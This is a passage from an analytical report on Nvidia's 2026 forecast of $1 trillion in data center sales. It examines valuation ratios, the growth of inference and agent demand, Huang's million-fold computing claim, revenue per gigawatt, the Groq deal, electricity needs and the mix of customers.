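The harshest criticism came from Raynovich (2026), in *How NVIDIA's GTC Hype Could Backfire*. He objected that Huang had given the number outside the normal guidance process and that it was hard to interpret. He also compared Nvidia with Lucent, a telecommunications equipment maker that helped its customers pay for its products and lost more than 90% of its value after the internet boom.

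Raynovich also argued that the forecast could conceal slowing growth. If Nvidia sold $400 billion in 2026 and $500 billion in 2027, he wrote, it could round the total up to $1 trillion while growing more slowly than before. He left out 2025 sales, which would bring the total to about $1.09 trillion, above Huang's minimum of $1 trillion. Including 2025 strengthens his argument, because Nvidia could then reach $1 trillion with almost no growth in 2027. Analysts' consensus forecast was for data center growth to slow from 74% in fiscal 2027 to about 32% in fiscal 2028.

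### What the price-to-earnings ratio can show

The price-to-earnings ratio (P/E) is a company's share price divided by its profit per share, which here means the profit analysts expect over the next 12 months. Investors usually pay a higher P/E for a company whose profits are growing fast because they expect each share to earn more later.

At the end of March, Nvidia's forward P/E, its share price divided by expected profit per share, was about 19.6, the lowest since early 2019, BNN Bloomberg reported. At a share price of $167.46, that implies an expected profit of about $8.54 per share. Investors were paying slightly less per dollar of expected profit for Nvidia than for the S&P 500, which had a P/E of about 20, although analysts expected Nvidia's profit to grow by more than 70% in its fiscal year and the S&P 500's by 19% in 2026.

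If Nvidia's profit grew by another 32% in the second year, in line with the consensus for data center sales, it would earn about $11.24 per share. If investors still paid 20 times earnings then, a share would cost about $225, or 34% more than they were paying in March.

Morningstar took the weak response to the keynote as a sign that investors doubted the forecast. Moore thought they were preparing for a later fall in profits that was "not yet in evidence". Both explanations fit the price, because a share is a claim on profits for as long as the company lasts. In the example, the first two years' profits come to less than $20 per share, about 12% of the price. Leaving aside Nvidia's cash and investments, the other 88% depends on later profits. An investor could therefore accept the $1 trillion forecast in full and still sell the shares, expecting orders to collapse in 2028.

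Part of the decline in Nvidia's P/E reflects lower prices for technology shares in general. Microsoft's P/E fell from 35 in August 2025 to about 20 in March 2026, and Alphabet's fell from almost 30 to 24 in under three months.

The ratio also depends on whose profit estimate is used, so investors who trust different analysts can disagree about whether the shares are cheap. According to S&P Global (2026), Nvidia's P/E in February was 24 on the consensus estimate for fiscal 2027, but it ranged from 19 to 29 on individual analysts' estimates at the same share price.

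## The argument that running AI models drives demand

Huang justified the $1 trillion forecast mainly by the growth of inference. He argued that AI had become good enough to do paid work, which takes far more computing than chatting. As a result, he said, customers would buy all the machines Nvidia could make. Figures from 2026 support this general argument, though some come from companies that benefit from it. They do not support his claim that demand for computing had risen a million-fold in two years, which was probably too high by a factor of a hundred or more.

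### From chatbots to agents

Huang attributed the growth to three kinds of AI product, according to NVIDIA's transcript of the keynote. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, began as a chatbot that answered immediately, usually in a few hundred tokens. Reasoning models followed in 2024 with OpenAI's o1. These models write out their working before answering, and the operator's machines must produce all of those tokens even if the user sees only the last few lines. Huang said o1 was only "a little bit larger" than earlier models, so most of the extra computing came from the extra tokens.

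Next came agents, which are AI models that use tools and keep working until they finish a task. Huang's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads files, writes code, tests it and tries again. At each step the model has to take account of what it has already done, so the tokens add up quickly. A chatbot might handle 1,000 tokens to answer a question about a faulty program, while an agent that repairs the program in 20 steps of 5,000 tokens each would handle 100,000. The computing rises by less than this because the operator can store and reuse the results of processing earlier text. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI directly, depending on the problem.

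Agents also make demand for computing less dependent on the number of human users. People can read only so many answers in a day, but agents can run all night unattended. Huang said that Nvidia, which has about 40,000 employees, would one day have 400,000 or even 4 million agents running continuously (Gerut, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, 2026).

In this argument, people pay for agents because the work is useful. AI companies that are short of computing power have to limit sales, so more machines would let them sell more tokens, and the income would pay for still more machines. Huang called this loop a "flywheel" in the keynote. When NVIDIA published its results in November 2025, he had called it "the virtuous cycle of AI" and said cloud GPUs were sold out.

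The last step of the argument is the weakest, because much of the money for new machines comes from investors who expect the income later. In August 2026 Kress said that the leading AI labs were "growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", which means that their income did not yet pay for the machines they wanted. She also said that venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such money is spent on computing. That would be about $280 billion, far more than the $164 billion of data center products Nvidia sold in the quarters that ended in April and July, though startups will not spend it all at once or only on Nvidia's machines.

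### The million-fold claim

Huang said that the computing needed for AI's work had risen roughly 10,000-fold in two years and that usage had "probably" risen 100-fold. Multiplying the two figures gives a million-fold increase.

He showed no measurements of either. He called the million-fold increase "the feeling that we all have" and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and every startup shared it. As signs of strong demand, he said that GPU rents were rising, startups had attracted $150 billion of venture capital, and all of Nvidia's software engineers used AI agents. He also said that companies that run AI models for others, such as Fireworks and Together, had grown 100-fold in a year. Only that last figure is a growth rate for AI use, and it describes young companies that started small.

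The 10,000-fold figure is hard to reconcile with what he said in August. If agents need at most 100 times as much computing as ordinary use, the earlier move to reasoning models must account for at least another 100-fold increase. If his August comparison already included reasoning, the total increase is at most 100-fold.

Multiplying the two figures also works only if the 10,000-fold increase in computing per task is an average over all tasks. If 1% of tasks needed 10,000 times as much computing and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise about 100-fold. With 100 times as many tasks, demand would rise about 10,000-fold, a hundredth of Huang's figure.

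Token counts can be used to check both figures together, because the total depends on how many tasks people run and how many tokens each task takes. The investor Tunguz calculated that Google's volume rose 52-fold in about a year, from 8.3 trillion tokens a month in December 2024 to over 430 trillion. He calls the second figure annualized, but it is based on 10 billion tokens a minute, which is about 430 trillion a month. At that pace, tokens would grow about 2,700-fold in two years. For computing to grow a million-fold, each token would also have to take about 370 times as much computing, but Huang had described the first reasoning model as only slightly larger than its predecessors.

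Nvidia's own sales grew far more slowly. Its data center revenue rose about fourfold over a similar period, from $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024 to $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Customers also still use machines they bought earlier, but including those purchases makes little difference. Nvidia's data center sales totaled about $63 billion in fiscal 2023 and 2024 and $309 billion in the next two years, a fivefold rise.

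Five times as many machines can do much more than five times the work if each machine is more efficient. The table uses a generous estimate of the efficiency gain from Hopper to Blackwell, a 50-fold figure that Huang attributed to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

| Source of extra capacity for inference | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More machines | 5 | Nvidia's sales over two-year periods |
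| More efficient hardware | 50 | SemiAnalysis's figure, as Huang quoted it |
| Better software on the same machines | 7 | An example from Huang's keynote |
| Machines moved from training to inference | 4 | Assumes a rise from 20% to 80% of all use |
| All four together | 7,000 | |

The true increase in capacity must have been smaller, because many customers still run older machines and the 50-fold gain probably includes some of the software improvements. Even if capacity had grown 7,000-fold, a million-fold increase would be more than 140 times larger. If unmet demand made up the difference, customers were getting less than 1% of the computing they wanted.

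There was unmet demand in 2026, but far less than that. In August Nvidia expected supply shortages to limit its revenue growth to about 70% in fiscal 2028, and said that demand was growing by 100%, Gerut reported. On those figures, Nvidia could supply about 85% of what its customers wanted.

The million-fold claim is therefore best taken as a figure of speech. To reach the $1 trillion forecast, Nvidia's quarterly sales had to average about 70% more than in January 2026, so the forecast does not depend on the claim being literally true.

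### Tokens per watt and a data center's income

Huang spent much of the keynote on how a data center makes money. Once a company has built one, he said, its power supply limits what it can produce, and "a one gigawatt factory will never become two". The data center's income is its power in watts, multiplied by the tokens per second it gets from each watt and by the price of a token.

The SemiAnalysis chart he showed plots tokens per watt against the speed at which each user receives tokens. Operators cannot maximize both. To produce a token, a GPU must read the model's parameters from memory, which takes much longer than doing the calculations for one user. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so that one read serves all of them. Larger groups produce more tokens per watt, but each user receives them more slowly.

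Faster answers are worth more to customers, though, especially programmers waiting for an agent to finish. Huang described a free service for people who accept slow answers, then faster services at $3, $6 and $45 per million tokens, and perhaps one day at $150. The table applies two of his prices to a one-gigawatt data center that sells every token it makes. The token production rates are assumptions chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

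| How the operator runs the data center | Tokens per second | Price per million tokens | Income per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| For volume | 100 million | $3 | $9.5 billion |
| For speed | 10 million | $45 | $14.2 billion |
| For speed, on machines half as efficient at it | 5 million | $45 | $7.1 billion |

In the second row, selling speed earns more than selling volume because the price is 15 times as high and output falls only to a tenth. On the less efficient machines in the third row, output falls to a twentieth, so the operator would earn more by selling volume. Income from selling speed is twice as high in the second row as in the third, with the same electricity and nearly the same building, so customers may gain from paying much more for the better machines. This is why Nvidia can raise its revenue per gigawatt with each generation.

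Huang also said that the wrong chips would be too expensive even if they were free, since an empty one-gigawatt site costs about $40 billion over 15 years. That figure seems high, because in *The finances of AI* the research group Epoch AI put the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion in May 2026, including the servers. Huang may have been adding 15 years of running costs.

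Huang's efficiency figures also need careful reading, because the gain varies by service. He said that Blackwell produced 35 times as many tokens per watt as Hopper, and that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had accused him of understating the gain and put it at 50 times. The 35-fold gain was for the services that earn the most. When Huang split a data center's power equally among four price levels, Blackwell earned only five times as much as Hopper, and Vera Rubin five times as much as Blackwell.

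Even the fivefold gain assumes that prices stay the same. One operator with new machines might achieve that gain, but if every operator can make several times as many tokens, competition will lower the price.

The highest prices also depend on mostly hypothetical customers. A researcher who used 50 million tokens a day at $150 per million would spend $7,500 a day, which Huang thought a research team would hardly notice. Later in the speech, he said he could see himself giving each engineer, on a salary of a few hundred thousand dollars, tokens worth about half that salary. At $7,500 a day, an engineer earning $300,000 would use up that budget in 20 working days.

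### The Groq deal

Nvidia's GPUs are weakest at the fast end of the curve. In 2025 Nvidia spent $20 billion to hire the team behind Groq, a startup that designed chips only for inference, and to license its technology, according to Oreskovic and to Huang's keynote. (Groq is unrelated to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company.) The price was less than half of Nvidia's profit for the quarter that ended in January 2026.

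Groq's chips are fast because they store the model's parameters in on-chip memory, where the chip can read them with very little delay. Software also sets the timing of every data transfer and calculation in advance, so the chip wastes no time on scheduling. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of space, and one Groq chip holds only 500 megabytes. It takes 576 of them to match the memory of a single Rubin GPU, and a trillion-parameter model in four-bit format would fill 1,000. Huang said this limited memory had kept Groq's chips out of the mainstream.

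Nvidia's solution is to divide each request between the two kinds of chip:

1. The Rubin GPUs read the user's input, which involves a great deal of calculation that they can do in parallel.
2. To write each new token, the model first looks back over the text so far. The Rubin GPUs do this too, because the stored results for a long text need a lot of memory.
3. The model then passes the result through a large part of its fixed parameters. The Groq chips hold those parameters and do this step quickly.

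The two kinds of chip exchange data constantly while the model generates text, so a slow connection would cancel the benefit. Nvidia connects them with Ethernet, a common type of network, using a special mode that Huang said cuts the delay by about half.

Huang claimed that adding Groq's chips raises output 35-fold for the most expensive services. He said the chips also allow speeds that Nvidia's main rack, the NVL72, cannot reach, because it "runs out of steam" when a service has to deliver 1,000 tokens a second rather than 400. He advised customers with a lot of programming work to use Groq's chips in about a quarter of the data center, and everyone else to buy only Vera Rubin.

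NVIDIA announced that the product, called Groq 3 LPX, was in full production by August 2026. Kress said that it had produced nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best system in one benchmark, and that the AI cloud provider Nebius would be the first to receive it in volume. Huang said that it produces fewer tokens in total, at a higher cost for each, so it suits services that can charge more. He said "the vast majority" of data centers would use only the NVL72.

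The $1 trillion forecast excludes Groq-based racks, so the Groq deal adds nothing to it directly. The deal does help protect the sales it counts, because customers who want very fast answers can add Groq's chips to their Rubin racks instead of buying a rival's inference chips. The deal also casts some doubt on Huang's claim that Nvidia's machines were already excellent at every kind of inference, since Nvidia would then have had much less reason to spend $20 billion.

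### Token use, revenue and rents

Google publishes one of the few regular series on AI use, the number of tokens its models process each minute for customers who connect their own software through an API (an interface between programs). Google (2025) reported 7 billion in October 2025, then more than 10 billion in its *Q4 earnings call* and more than 16 billion in its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). By October 2026 the figure was nearly 32 billion, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

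| Results for | Tokens per minute | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 10 billion | +43% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over 16 billion | +60% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 23 billion (calculated) | +43% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | +40% |

That is growth of 4.6 times in a year, with no clear sign of slowing. The series counts a token from a small, cheap model the same as one from a large model, and it leaves out Google's own products. Google also does much of this work on chips it designs itself, so the growth is better evidence of demand for AI than of demand for Nvidia's chips.

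Google's cloud revenue also rose. It was up 63% in the first quarter of 2026, when it passed $20 billion for the first time, and up 82% in the second, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed to demand for AI. The backlog of cloud contracts roughly tripled in six months, from $155 billion to more than $460 billion. This shows that customers were willing to commit to buying cloud services, but because the contracts can run for years, the backlog doesn't measure how much computing customers lacked at the time.

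The AI labs grew faster still. Epoch AI estimates that by May 2026 Anthropic was bringing in about $14 million in annual revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. It found it unusual for companies with tens of billions of dollars in annualized revenue to keep raising revenue per employee so quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

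Kress said in August that nearly 20 AI startups had annualized revenue of more than $1 billion, up from 13 at the end of 2025. These figures fit Huang's claim that useful work brings in paying customers, but they do not show whether the customers earn more from AI than they pay for it. Gerut reported that Bill Birmingham, a managing director at Rex Financial, wrote that the return was "still unknown" and thought it dangerous that Nvidia was raising its prices by about 15% in the meantime.

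Rents for older GPUs would be a good test of whether computing is scarce, but they are the least certain part of the argument. New machines make tokens far more cheaply, so rents for old ones should normally fall unless customers are so short of computing that they take whatever they can get. Huang said that the cloud price of Ampere GPUs, which Nvidia began shipping about six years earlier, was rising and that prices for renting at short notice were "skyrocketing". He gave no prices. Richard Windsor, the independent analyst, thought competition was pushing the price of computing down. Kress's statement in August that every cloud was making full use of Nvidia's machines supports Huang, but it comes from the company that sells them.

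### Two readings of falling cost

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark test falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The rate varies widely between tests. The cost of correctly answering 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running language models, cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on a mathematics contest to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

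One reading is that falling costs will reduce the need for Nvidia's machines. A company could pay about a thirteenth as much for the same work next year, and might not need a data center. Models that run on a single consumer GPU match the best models from a year or less earlier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If most customers are content with what AI can do now, Nvidia's biggest buyers have ordered far too much hardware.

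On the other reading, cheaper AI increases use so much that total spending rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than cost falls. If the cost of a task drops 13-fold and people run 26 times as many tasks, they spend twice as much.

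So far the data support the second reading. Nvidia's data center revenue was 110% higher in the quarter that ended in October 2026 than in the same quarter a year earlier, even as AI became much cheaper. The labs' spending on computing rose three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI also estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power, because newer chips have better memory and connections. Nvidia still expected to be short of supplies until at least the end of fiscal 2028. If people's needs were fixed, such a large increase in capacity should have left machines idle.

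Google's token traffic grew 4.6-fold in a year, well short of 13-fold, so many customers evidently spent their savings on better models rather than mainly on more of the same. Those models cost more per token than the cheapest model that could match last year's results. This shift helps Nvidia as long as better models keep appearing and people find them worth the extra money. Low prices were only part of the reason for the growth, since agents could do work in 2026 that no earlier model could have done at any price.

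Some of the spending is weak evidence for either reading. The labs' bills include training, which they would pay for even if inference cost nothing, and investors provided part of the money. Customers also ordered many of these machines a year or more ahead, guessing how much people would use AI once the machines arrived. That guess could be wrong even if use grew. If the cost of a task fell to one-thirteenth of its previous level in 2027 and people ran ten times as many tasks, spending on those tasks would still drop by 23%.

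## What $1 trillion means in racks and electricity

At the rates Nvidia gave in August 2026, $1 trillion of Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems would need 25 to 40 gigawatts of electricity, most likely about 34. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and New York State's demand peaks at about 31 gigawatts. The systems would fill about 190,000 NVL72 racks. Nvidia sold nearly a quarter of them in 2025. The rest would take up most of the data center capacity under construction worldwide late that year.

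### Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt

On Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call, Kress put the company's "revenue opportunity" for each gigawatt of data center at about $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Grace Blackwell (Blackwell GPUs paired with Grace CPUs) and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang repeated these figures when answering questions. The Vera Rubin figure covers the CPUs, the GPUs, NVLink, the networks between racks, and the Groq-based chips.

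An "opportunity" is what Nvidia earns if the customer buys everything it offers. A customer that uses another company's network switches pays Nvidia less. The $1 trillion also excludes the Groq-based racks, so converting it at $40 billion per gigawatt slightly understates the number of gigawatts.

Huang had given different figures in 2025, first on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) and then on Nvidia's November call.

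| Date | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin | Whole data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | | About $35 billion, generation not stated | | $50 billion to $60 billion |
| November 2025 | $20 billion to $25 billion | About $30 billion | "Probably higher" | |
| August 2026 | $18 billion | $25 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion |

Huang gave the November figures when Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked which rate the $500 billion forecast assumed, but he did not say which one it was. In August, neither he nor Kress explained why the Blackwell figure had dropped by $5 billion.

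### From dollars to gigawatts

The $1 trillion would correspond to 40 gigawatts if it all went on Blackwell, at $25 billion per gigawatt, or 25 gigawatts if it all went on Vera Rubin.

Sales to date narrow the range. Nvidia's data center revenue from late January 2025 to October 25, 2026 was about $465 billion. Vera Rubin accounted for only $20 billion of that, all in the last quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nearly all of the other $445 billion was Blackwell. The table shows how the total depends on what customers buy with the remaining $535 billion.

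| Blackwell's share of the remaining sales | Blackwell in total | Vera Rubin in total | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $445 billion | $555 billion | 32 gigawatts |
| One third | $624 billion | $376 billion | 34 gigawatts |
| Two thirds | $802 billion | $198 billion | 37 gigawatts |

The middle row is the most plausible. Vera Rubin made up about a fifth of data center revenue in its first quarter, and Nvidia expected its supply to grow, so Blackwell should decline gradually over 2027. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein estimated in August that Nvidia's new guidance implied about $200 billion in sales beyond the $1 trillion, which would add another 5 gigawatts at the Vera Rubin rate.

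### From dollars to racks

Nvidia does not publish rack prices, and the reported ones vary widely. A source told Tom's Hardware what buyers were paying for three kinds of NVL72: the GB200 (the original Blackwell version), the GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) and Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* gives the bank Morgan Stanley's estimates for hyperscalers. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports a higher estimate from Bernstein. The best evidence for the GB300 is Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), which is based on actual purchase orders. Those orders were small, and large buyers probably pay less.

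| Rack | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $2.8 million to $3.4 million | Tom's Hardware's source |
| GB300 | About $4 million | Morgan Stanley |
| GB300 | Just under $5 million | Purchase orders |
| GB300 | $6 million to $6.5 million | Tom's Hardware's source |
| Vera Rubin | $5 million to $7 million | Tom's Hardware's source |
| Vera Rubin | About $7.8 million | Morgan Stanley |
| Vera Rubin | $9.1 million | Bernstein |

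Huang's October 2025 figures implied an average of about $50,000 per GPU package, or $3.6 million for a rack of 72. For $624 billion, customers could buy 125,000 to 173,000 Blackwell racks at $3.6 million to $5 million each. For $376 billion, they could buy 41,000 to 48,000 Vera Rubin racks at $7.8 million to $9.1 million each. Together, that is about 165,000 to 220,000 racks, holding 12 million to 16 million GPUs.

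The count is in rack equivalents because Nvidia also sells Blackwell GPUs in smaller servers. The estimate has two errors that partly cancel. Part of each rack's price goes to other companies, which makes the count too low, and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from networking equipment outside the racks, which makes it too high.

A planned campus in Portsmouth offers a check on the Vera Rubin figures. Kress said its first 4.25 gigawatts could hold about 1.5 million GPUs of each generation. That is about 4,900 racks per gigawatt. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would earn $8.2 million per rack, which is within the range of the two banks' estimates.

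Nvidia didn't say whether the gigawatts in its Blackwell figures refer to IT power, which is what a data center's computers draw, or total power, which also covers cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts total power at about 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for others.

A GB300 rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, and Nvidia's products make up about 92% of its value. At $4 million to $5 million a rack, Nvidia would earn $27 billion to $34 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $21 billion to $26 billion per gigawatt of total power. Huang's November 2025 figure of $30 billion per gigawatt fits the first range, and the August 2026 figure of $25 billion fits the second. A switch from IT power to total power could therefore explain the drop, though these estimates leave out the network between racks. If the August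 rates instead refer to IT power, the forecast sales would require 41 to 48 gigawatts of total power rather than 34.

### Compared with the world's data centers

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the five largest makers through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run at full power, including cooling and other overheads. Nvidia's 2025 sales, at the Blackwell rate, account for nearly 8 of the forecast's 34 gigawatts. The remaining 27 or so would nearly double the world's AI capacity in two years, even without any other company's chips.

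More than 23 gigawatts of data center IT capacity was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, according to *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, a report from the research firm BloombergNEF (Arnold, 2026). Nvidia's 27 gigawatts of total power corresponds to about 20 gigawatts of IT power, nearly 90% of the capacity under construction. Rival AI chips and ordinary servers will need some of that capacity too, so the forecast also depends on projects started after September 2025 and on customers replacing older machines. A company that replaces Hopper systems with Vera Rubin can use the same grid connection, but it may have to rebuild much of the data center's interior because by 2027 a single advanced rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

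According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030 under its central projection (Spencer and Singh, 2026, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*). If use grows at a steady rate, it will rise by about 150 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2027. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, so Nvidia's 27 gigawatts, running at an assumed 70% of full power on average, would use about 165 terawatt-hours a year.

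Nvidia's products alone therefore seem to need more than all the growth the IEA expects. Part of the gap comes from timing, since racks sold in late 2027 will run mostly in 2028, and part comes from new racks replacing old machines. But the IEA also thinks shortages of power equipment and chips make faster growth unlikely in the next few years. If it is right, some of Nvidia's customers will not have their sites ready on time.

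But AI clouds have been adding capacity quickly. Kress expected Nvidia's AI cloud partners to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers had more than tripled in 18 months.

### How a site gets power

Huang said in August that customers often have to secure land, power and a "shell" (a building without its computers) two or three years in advance. A customer that began looking in March would probably have been too late for the forecast period, so sales in 2027 depend mostly on sites that customers had already found.

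A developer usually starts by applying to the local grid operator, which studies whether its power lines can carry the extra load. If they can't, someone has to build new lines or substations. The site also needs transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a level its equipment can use. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), lists grid connections, new transmission lines, transformers and gas turbines on a timeline of bottlenecks that runs to six years.

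More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are stalled in queues for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centers, so it doesn't measure data center demand alone. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect fairly soon. With a flexible connection, for example, a data center might get power earlier if it agrees to use less when the grid is strained.

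Some American developers plan to avoid the wait by building their own gas-fired power stations. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of these projects, but only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply just 15 to 27 gigawatts of data center power by 2030. Turbines are also scarce because orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A data center that relies on its own gas plant needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generating capacity for each gigawatt it uses, because its power must be reliable and its load can swing by more than half within a second. The first small nuclear reactors planned for data centers should open around 2030, too late to help.

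### Selling more per gigawatt

If customers can power only 10 gigawatts of new systems in a year, Nvidia can sell them $250 billion of Blackwell systems or $400 billion of Vera Rubin systems, which is 60% more for the same electricity. A shortage of power therefore limits Nvidia less than it limits the companies that build data centers. Huang said Nvidia's sales per gigawatt would keep rising after Vera Rubin, and that fitting "$1 trillion of compute into 1 gigawatt" would be "a fantastic outcome".

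Customers accept the higher price because they get more tokens from each watt. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports early SemiAnalysis tests in which Vera Rubin did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 on one AI model, and 5 times as much per dollar. Kress claimed 30 times the output per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra, but did not say for which service. The SemiAnalysis figures imply that Vera Rubin costs only about 8% more per megawatt than the GB200, which is hard to reconcile with a 60% rise in Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt. Even if the cost per megawatt rose by 60%, customers would get more than three times as much work per dollar.

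Electricity is also a small part of the cost of these machines, though it is hard to get. Data Gravity estimates that a GB300 rack costs about $5.7 million to buy and install, and that five years of electricity for it costs about $1.1 million, even at the high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator with a scarce grid connection therefore has little reason to save money on computers.

The argument works only while power limits customers more than budget does. If budget is the tighter limit, a higher price per gigawatt doesn't increase Nvidia's sales. A customer with $250 billion to spend on Nvidia's products could fill 10 gigawatts with Blackwell but only 6.25 with Vera Rubin. Lockwood (2026) criticized Huang's keynote on similar grounds in *GTC 2026 recap*, saying that revenue per gigawatt ignores what the customer has to invest first. He guessed that Vera Rubin might cost nearly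 five times as much per watt as Blackwell, but Nvidia's August figures put the ratio at 1.6.

Customers would spend about $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion in total, including the $1 trillion they pay Nvidia, less whatever they save by reusing existing sites. Huang puts the cost of a gigawatt of data center at $60 billion, which leaves $20 billion after Nvidia's share for the building, power equipment, cooling and other companies' hardware. Epoch AI estimated $38 billion in May 2026, which would leave $13 billion after $25 billion of Blackwell systems. Across 34 gigawatts, these other costs would total $440 billion to $680 billion.

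### Systems waiting for power

Nvidia can record a sale before a rack is running, so a rack in a warehouse counts toward the forecast the same as one in use. Nvidia could therefore reach $1 trillion even if its customers fall behind in getting their sites ready, though those customers would probably order less afterwards.

This had already begun to happen at Microsoft in 2025. That autumn, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that he was short of powered buildings, not chips, and that he had chips he could not plug in. He did not say how many. Epoch AI's estimates of who uses AI chips also allow for a delay between Nvidia's sale and the day the chips go into service, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

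Evidence from 2026 suggests that hyperscalers left few systems idle. They needed only about a month to get Vera Rubin working in their data centers, compared with about two for Grace Blackwell, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Kress said in August that clouds were making full use of Nvidia's machines, but this is weaker evidence because it may not cover machines they had yet to install. On the same call, James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the main constraints, including power and buildings. Huang declined and said only that "our entire supply chain is challenged".

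## Who buys the systems

Hyperscalers bought 56% of the data center products Nvidia sold in the quarter ended October 25, 2026. AI clouds, other companies and governments bought most of the rest. The split was close to the 60/40 that Huang described in March, and even closer to the split in spring 2025. But the final users are less varied than the buyers, because many buyers rent their machines to the same few AI labs.

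### The split in Nvidia's accounts

In March 2026 Huang said that the five largest hyperscalers made up 60% of Nvidia's business. If that share held for the whole forecast, those five companies would account for $600 billion of the $1 trillion.

Since the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia has made a similar split in its data center revenue, dividing it into "Hyperscale" and "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" (ACIE), according to its quarterly filing published in August (Nvidia, 2026). Kress said that ACIE covers AI clouds, enterprises and "sovereign" customers, meaning national or government-backed AI projects (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026).

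In the filing's note on the split, Nvidia does not name the companies in either group or say whether Hyperscale is limited to Huang's five. During the July quarter, it moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and adjusted the earlier figures to match.

The table compares three quarters of 2025 with the same three quarters of 2026. The July figures come from the filing, and the October 2026 figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The April figures are the half-year totals minus the July figures. The October 2025 figures are calculated from ACIE's reported growth of 195% over the following year.

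| Quarter ended | Hyperscale | ACIE | Hyperscale's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $22.3 billion | $16.9 billion | 57% |
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

In the year to October 2026, ACIE revenue nearly tripled, while Hyperscale revenue grew about 71%. ACIE accounted for $31 billion of the $56 billion increase in quarterly data center revenue. This one-year comparison exaggerates the shift away from the hyperscalers, because ACIE revenue was flat through much of 2025 while Hyperscale revenue grew rapidly. From April 2025 to October 2026, revenue from both groups grew about 2.7- or 2.8-fold, and their shares barely changed.

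The mix is also hard to predict, even for Nvidia. In August, Kress expected ACIE to drive most of the next quarter's growth and hyperscaler growth to speed up later. Instead, Hyperscale revenue rose 23% from the previous quarter and ACIE revenue rose 18%.

### Hyperscalers

Hyperscalers buy Nvidia's systems to rent to their cloud customers and to run their own products. Huang said in August that they were racing to install more because their revenue and profits rise when new machines come into use. Kress put the cloud industry's backlog of signed contracts at more than $2 trillion.

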